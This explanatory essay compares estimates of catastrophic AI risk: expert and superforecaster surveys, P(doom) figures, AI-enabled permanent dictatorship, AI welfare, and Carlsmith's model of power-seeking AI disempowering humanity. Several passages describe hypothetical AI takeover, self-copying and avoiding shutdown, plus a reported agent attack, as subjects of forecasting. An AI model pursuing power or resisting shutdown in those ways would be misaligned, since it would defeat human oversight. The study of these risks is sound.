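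The study's two thresholds for catastrophe, $100 billion in losses and a million deaths, cause a bigger problem. If the two are equally bad, each death is worth $100,000. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $13 trillion, 130 times the study's financial threshold. Even at $1 million a life, a million deaths would be ten times as bad as the financial threshold.

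The financial threshold of $100 billion is about $12 for each person in the world, or roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could pass this threshold without killing anyone, so a 12.8% chance that false information causes a "catastrophe" doesn't mean a 12.8% chance of mass death.

The implied dollar value of a life also changes along the scale. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death at its upper limit. Saeri and colleagues originally used $10 billion as the threshold for catastrophe too, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause that much damage every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds for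 different harms may not be equivalent.

The mismatch matters less for some disasters than for others. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report to the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. That loss would have been more than $4 trillion in 2019. Such a pandemic would pass the financial threshold about 40 times over and the death threshold 50 to 80 times over, so it would count as a catastrophe by either measure. A cyberattack or a stock market crash is far more likely to pass only the financial threshold.

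The scale also has no level above catastrophic, so a million deaths and human extinction both score 5. If each danger in the worked example does negligible harm when its disaster doesn't happen, the 20% chance of a million deaths has an average severity of 1.8 and the 1% chance of extinction has an average of 1.04. The study's method would therefore rank the smaller disaster well above extinction, although the expected deaths from extinction are 400 times higher.

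The study is still good evidence that many specialists expect several dangers to cause serious harm within five years, and that they don't think one is far more serious than the others. It doesn't show which danger is most likely to end in extinction, because nobody asked the experts that. In earlier forecasting tournaments, the estimates for 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were for much larger disasters, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case.

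### Why the lists differ

80,000 Hours has long put power-seeking AI systems at or near the top of its list of the world's problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several challenges without ranking them. These include AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the lock-in of particular values, the treatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, and who gets to claim resources in space.

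Some of the differences from the Delphi study arise because its experts considered only the years up to 2030, and hardly anyone expects a struggle over the solar system's resources by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse include such a struggle because the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so whoever first captured much of the rest could gain a lead that nobody else could overcome. Environmental harm and unemployment are much more prominent in the Delphi results, partly because they have already begun.

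Much of the remaining disagreement comes from values. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, so it cares most about permanent harms. On this view, whether recovery is possible can outweigh almost every other difference between two equally likely dangers. The Delphi scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, property damage and unequal treatment, but not the loss of future generations.

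People can also accept this reasoning for one danger and reject it for another. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, supports using expected harm to show how badly governments have prepared for pandemics. The 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at only $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. But Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with extending the method to the far future or to extinction caused by AI. They think warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and they see AI as amplifying existing dangers. Pandemics have happened many times and AI has never wiped out a species, which is a sensible reason to treat the two differently, but the lack of precedents makes the probability of extinction by AI uncertain, not necessarily low.

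Concentration of power appears on all these lists, but the term doesn't always refer to the same outcome. The Delphi study's category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality, so an expert could give it a high score while expecting nothing worse than a few extremely rich companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean a small group ruling everyone else, perhaps permanently.

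### Experts who put present dangers first

In November 2026 WIRED asked specialists from several fields what worried them about AI. Mediafax's Romanian summary, *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, reports that most thought safeguards were falling behind the technology, although they named very different dangers.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss human extinction without measurable evidence, while specific technical dangers need rigorous testing. A near-term danger can still be enormous. For example, she fears that people will use AI models to help run nuclear systems, where unreliable software could cause a catastrophic failure.

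Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project worries about workers. She says a Stanford study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 19% since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. She doesn't think whole professions are bound to disappear, but new jobs may lack the protections that workers have now. John DeNero, who teaches at Berkeley, sees students turning to AI before they have struggled with a problem themselves. He warns that if schools take ten years to adapt, a generation may never master basic academic skills.

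Other members of the panel raised risks closer to those in the lists above. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, named engineered pathogens. Kapoor expects attackers to gain a temporary advantage over computer security teams in the next few years. Yoshua Bengio warned about the concentration of power and described the races between countries and between companies as struggles for dominance. He called for slower development of the most advanced systems.

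The advantage of putting present dangers first is that people can measure them, test remedies and correct mistakes, none of which is possible with an event that has never happened. But the time left to act may be shortest for a danger that nobody can measure yet. If a coup or a loss of control became possible only after an intelligence explosion had started, people who waited for good evidence might have too little time left to prevent it.

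People who worry mostly about the future also disagree about whether the bigger danger is humans losing control of AI or that control being centralised. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) contrasts the views of Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yann LeCun. Scher expects a catastrophe if people build superintelligent AI with current methods. LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of a takeover by AI. He believes the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will stand between people and nearly all the information they receive.

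### When a dictatorship is worse than a deadlier disaster

A worldwide dictatorship might kill far fewer people than a pandemic and still be worse, if it lasted long enough. Suppose a pandemic killed 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 years. The loss would be four billion years of life. Now suppose a dictatorship killed nobody but made life 10% worse for eight billion people. Each year, the harm would be equivalent to losing 800 million years of life, so it would match the pandemic's after five years. If the dictatorship made life only 1% worse, this would take 50 years.

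Both percentages are invented, and many people would reject the whole calculation, perhaps because they think no amount of mild oppression could be as bad as 100 million deaths. But anyone who thinks some amount would be as bad has to conclude that a permanent dictatorship would eventually be worse. The comparison then depends heavily on how long a dictatorship could last.

Few regimes or institutions have lasted for many centuries. Successive Chinese dynasties selected officials through examinations for about 1,300 years, with interruptions. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan for more than 260 years and strictly limited contact with foreigners, but their government fell within 15 years of American warships arriving in 1853. Many modern dictatorships have ended sooner because the ruler died, the economy failed, a foreign power intervened or soldiers stopped obeying orders.

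MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could remove several of these limits. A ruler could leave instructions to AI systems that don't age and can be copied exactly. AI could also watch for dissent and replace soldiers who might refuse an order. A regime that governed the whole world would also have no foreign rivals.

In a simple model, a regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average, and its chance of surviving for 500 years is about 1 in 24,000. If AI cut the yearly chance of falling to 0.1%, the chance of surviving that long would be about 60%. The model assumes that the yearly chance never changes, which is doubtful. Over five centuries, the rulers might quarrel, their AI systems might fail in ways nobody planned for, or later rulers might want something different.

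No regime has ever governed the whole world, so we can't estimate the yearly chance from history. Saeri and colleagues gave "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of a catastrophic outcome, on the same level as a million deaths, but noted that it might belong closer to 100 million. Even that might be far too low for a dictatorship that lasted thousands of years.

Lock-in isn't always bad. Most people would be glad of a worldwide ban on slavery that was very hard to reverse. But good intentions don't make lock-in safe, because people in most past centuries would have confidently locked in some practices that we now find appalling.

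### Whether harm to AI systems counts

The comparisons so far count only harm to people, but AI systems could become the largest group of victims if they can suffer. If they can't, people might waste a lot of effort on a problem that doesn't exist.

A being has *moral status* if its interests matter for its own sake. Damaging a car wrongs its owner, but hurting a dog also wrongs the dog, because the dog can feel pain. Many philosophers therefore think AI systems' moral status depends on whether they have experiences, particularly ones that feel good or bad. Some think experience arises from the right kind of information processing, which a computer could in principle carry out. Others think it requires a living body with needs of its own, in which case a computer could imitate a mind perfectly without feeling anything.

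Asking an AI system whether it has feelings doesn't settle the question, because language models learn from so much human writing about feelings that they can describe pain convincingly whether or not they feel any. Developers can also train a model to claim or deny having experiences. Researchers can look inside a model for processes that some theories associate with experience, but that helps only if one of those theories is right.

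The number of digital minds could become very large. Epoch's 2025 estimate put the number of "digital workers" at seven million. If that number grew 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for AI research effort, digital workers would outnumber people in a little over two years. These figures measure work, though, and nobody knows how to convert them into a number of minds. A million copies of one model might be a million individuals or only one, and a company might start and delete them all within a day.

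Suppose there were ten billion such systems, with a 1% chance that they have experiences as important as a person's. The expected number of beings whose welfare matters would be 100 million, more than the population of Germany. The arithmetic is the same as for a 1% chance of extinction, but here the 1% reflects uncertainty about whether the systems have experiences, rather than about a future event, and researchers might never resolve it. Any experiences could also be good, in which case creating the systems might be a benefit.

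The Delphi study included the welfare of AI systems among its 24 risks, but none of its ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the scale for human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. The researchers therefore left the AI welfare ratings out of their main figures, and they caution that the low ratings don't mean the experts thought the risk was unimportant. They say the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

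Mistakes about whether AI systems have feelings could be harmful in either direction. If people wrongly decide that these systems feel nothing, companies could create suffering on a huge scale because doing so is profitable. People who make the opposite mistake may hesitate to switch off a dangerous system, or may give legal rights and political influence to software that has no welfare to protect.

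## What experts and forecasters estimate

People often call their estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term has suddenly become mainstream. Published estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to near-certainty. Some summarise the answers of more than a thousand researchers, and others are one person's reply to an interviewer. They also refer to different events, and many don't include a date by which the event would happen.

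### Surveys of AI researchers

The most familiar figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit on when this might happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

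AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

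The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when a modest number of them move from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. About a quarter gave at least 25%.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey, the median estimate among 296 researchers was lower still, at a 2% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "extremely bad", with extinction as the example. The question was worded differently, so we can't simply read the three medians as a trend.

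With a response rate of 10%, the survey's mean could be far from the mean for everyone invited. If the nine in ten who didn't reply would have said 2% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 3.6% instead of 18%. Nothing suggests that they would have, and researchers with high estimates may have ignored the email too. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places it drew names from. The answers are also nearly two years old, so they don't reflect anything AI agents did in 2026.

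### Superforecasters and AI experts

AI researchers may understand the technology without being good at prediction. *Superforecasters* are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly short-range ones about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and experts together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October and ended a month before ChatGPT was released. The 169 participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

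Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. One argument for the lower extinction figures was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them all. Participants who argued for higher figures replied that an AI system might only need to succeed once.

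Because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, on the theory that people who do this well also forecast well. The participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of the AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may just mean that they knew one another's views.

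The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 but gives no response rate. The institute again asked about AI killing more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. These are the most recent figures from a large group that answered a precise question, but the survey ended a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

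### Personal estimates in autumn 2026

The much higher numbers that made headlines that autumn came from individuals. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he considers the risk from present chatbots low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

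Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He had earlier called such figures wild guesses that express a gut feeling. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments shouldn't rely on these numbers at all.

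Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he didn't give a timeframe. The same article cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects regulation could accept that figure and still think extinction unlikely.

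Others gave no number. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but "meaningful" might mean 2% or 30%.

Irving was one of twelve current and former AI company employees in a series of interviews published by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Another was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk at 10% or more and called that an absurdly high number. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety staff are heavily represented. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand also has less reason to give an interview about it, and such an estimate is less likely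 to make headlines.

These people may still know something the surveys don't capture, because some of them work with models that nobody outside their companies has seen. They also have mixed incentives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* mentions the suspicion that leading companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. That motive is unlikely to explain why Coxon left.

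### Matching the event and the date

Personal estimates can change meaning as people repeat them. The International Business Times gives Dario Amodei's estimate as a 10–25% chance of a "civilizational catastrophe". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. These are different claims, because a civilisational catastrophe could leave billions alive.

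Time spans matter just as much. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every decade, the total chance by 2100 would be about 54%. Hubinger's figure and Irving's could therefore describe the same expectations over different periods. We can't tell whether they do, since Irving gave no period and Hubinger may think most of the danger will come in the next ten years.

To avoid these two sources of confusion, the table compares AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates for the same event and deadline. The 2022 figures are from the tournament and the 2026 figures are from the panel.

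| Event | Deadline | Year asked | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 2022 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2022 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2026 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | 2022 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 |
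| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | 2026 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 2022 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 2026 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 2026 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |

By 2026 the superforecasters' and experts' estimates on the same question were within a factor of about three of each other. Part of the change is that superforecasters became more worried about the near future. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though it covered less than five years instead of eight. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 fell by more than half, but this may be because different people were asked, since the tournament had only about 30 AI experts and the panel recruited its own.

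Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about the smallest event, so they evidently don't think AI is safe. But they think it much less likely than experts do that harm would grow from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, $100 billion of damage would already qualify as a catastrophe.

Forecasters disagree even when they are estimating the same event. If AI killed everyone within the next decade, it would almost certainly also have killed more than 10% of people within a five-year period. So Hubinger must put the chance of the panel's catastrophe above 10% by about 2036, while the median expert puts it at 2% by 2050.

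Events also differ in ways that a death toll doesn't capture. If AI systems took over the world but left people alive and powerless, that would count as a disaster in the AI Impacts survey but not in the tournament or on the panel. People can also disagree about whether AI caused a catastrophe. One panellist thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths would involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. Another might blame AI for the same deaths, for example if a commander started a nuclear war after a faulty AI warning.

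### Wording and who answers

Forecasts of when machines will overtake people can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts isn't sure of the reason.

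Some critics think the extinction question is misleading. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the question and connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its methods are, partly because it hadn't described them well enough.

People may also think of extinction only when asked about it. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is compatible with the median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. In that survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information,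 compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

The choice of respondents can change the result even more. People who came to a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the mean among the researchers surveyed in 2023. They were asked a slightly different question, about AI development that continues "unimpeded", but people who attend such an event are also more likely to be worried already.

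*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments for taking the risk seriously. But people who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to study them, so safety researchers would be unusually worried even if the arguments were bad.

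Asking AI models doesn't avoid the problem of choosing respondents. When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the typical answer was about 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cautions that the models were probably echoing published polls. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks four leading models for regular forecasts. In September 2026, their median forecast for AI killing at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures were roughly two to three times as high as the experts'. One leading model had recently matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. However, none of the test's questions with known outcomes resembles a forecast for 2100.

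### Expectations of AI progress

People who expect AI to remain a useful assistant for decades have little reason to fear that it will take over soon. To measure how much the expected pace of progress affects risk estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel to consider two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2030, their median estimates were 0.08% and 1%.

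Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous, but they disagreed about how people would respond. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before hundreds of millions died.

The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened. This doesn't directly show how likely the panel thinks that scenario is, because an expert who was certain of slow progress could still predict that 23% of colleagues would disagree. The institute first reported the figure as a 23% probability, then corrected it after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

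In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with an expected date of 2050 if that happens. The definition is demanding, since the AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Still, a 10% chance of superintelligence killing everyone by 2036 is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI around 2050.

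But the disagreement remained when the institute asked participants, after the 2022 tournament, to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to try to find out why people disagree about AI risk. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. The institute found the concerned experts through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the institute selected people who disagreed, the gap between their views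 doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

The sceptical and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, talking and making forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

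"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years. For a less extreme event, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median estimate was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe. Much of the dispute was about whether humanity could recover.

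Both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage.

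The two groups differed much less in their forecasts over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well, but they expected any disaster to take much longer than the concerned group did.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a gap of nearly 23. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and new lethal technologies, whereas the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe, so evidence that persuaded one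 group might not persuade the other.

The two groups' answers to these questions rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. On that view, a future with AI much more capable than people looks bad unless something intervenes. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this difference partly explains the concerned group's longer chains of reasoning, because anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can simply say that nothing like it has ever happened.

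### The record on AI progress

We can't yet score forecasts of extinction, but we can check what the same forecasters predicted about AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

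They did worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated its progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored significantly higher than expected on three well-known tests, including one of competition mathematics. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written summary that attributes its figures to the institute, says superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If those figures are right, both groups had thought the results unlikely.

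Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well AI would do on a difficult programming test, and the median expert expected the best score in 2026 to be 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that performance had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts also fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

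This is a reason to give more weight to the estimates for rapid progress, but it isn't enough to support the personal estimates of autumn 2026. When the panel assumed rapid progress, both groups' figures roughly doubled, which would put the superforecasters at around 5% by 2100. The rest of their disagreement with Hubinger is about whether capable AI would turn on people and whether people could stop it, and mathematics test scores are weak evidence on either question. Most of the questions from the 2023 study resolve in 2030. The results will show which side better understood the AI of that year, though the institute asks how much a good record on 2030 should make us trust a forecast for 2100.

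## Whether the scale of the risk can be estimated

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes three ways a forecaster can try to justify a probability. She can point to how often similar events have happened, derive the figure from a theory that has passed tests, or ask people to trust her judgement because her earlier forecasts were accurate. The essay argues that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. When AI as Normal Technology republished it in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

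### Frequencies, theories and track records

Car insurers can estimate risk well from the frequency of accidents in a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, such as drivers of the same age in the same city. Choosing a slightly different set might change the estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these involved anyone losing control of a machine more capable than people, so it's unclear why their frequency should tell us the risk from AI.

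A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how their frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. They can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because the same physics governs both. Nobody has a comparable theory of how companies will develop AI or how governments will respond.

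The remaining way to estimate the risk is to rely on people's judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Their written reasons were mostly speculation about what AI systems might do, without quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers and still have a good track record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

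Those numbers are so large partly because few of the questions concern rare events. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happened, we would have good reason to think she was too pessimistic, because if she were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. It is harder to find hundreds of past events that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for her record on them to be relevant.

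Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. Worried people are more likely to take up the subject, and one scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to prove their case. That is a defensible rule for governments, but we can't use it to determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

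People who agree on a probability can still interpret it differently. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

### Deciding without a number

The philosopher Carissa Véliz also distrusts these forecasts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth than another group's figure of about 30%, and that judgment is itself a rough estimate.

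It is hard to avoid estimating the scale of the risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) points out that our actions often amount to bets about the future even if nobody states a forecast. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a measure that would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. If it values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the measure is worth the money as long as the chance of extinction is above roughly 1 in 80,000. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance is lower than that or the measure wouldn't work. Nobody can check that assumption if officials never state a figure.

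The example also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor are worried. Many far-fetched dangers could pass such a low threshold, and the claim that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as the estimate of the risk itself.

A lack of evidence doesn't make the probability low. If we can't estimate a risk, we have no more reason to call it 0.01% than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, which is also speculative. The comparison is imperfect because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build advanced AI, and there is no similar effort to bring about an alien invasion.

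Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know that the risk is low, and they don't object to forecasting it as research. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They think restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

A reader commenting on the 2024 essay questions its confidence on this point, given its claim that the risk is too uncertain to estimate. The reader also asks whether policies should have to work if the risk is high. If governments accept only measures that are worthwhile at negligible risk, they will reject expensive measures that are worthwhile only at high risk. Rejecting those measures makes sense only if high risk is unlikely, so this approach also relies on an estimate.

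### Carlsmith's six conditions

An estimate is easier to criticise if its author splits it into parts. Carlsmith did this for one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody intended them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. These are the "strategic agents" in the table.

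Each probability assumes that all the conditions above it hold. The last two columns show what happens if the first five probabilities are ten percentage points lower or higher.

| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
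| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some agents in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the others. For Carlsmith's own estimates, this gives

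0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Hardly anyone could say whether one of these probabilities should be 40% or 50%. But if all five are off by that much in the same direction, the result can more than double or fall by almost two-thirds.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every condition, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He acknowledged that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also thought that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and acknowledged that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

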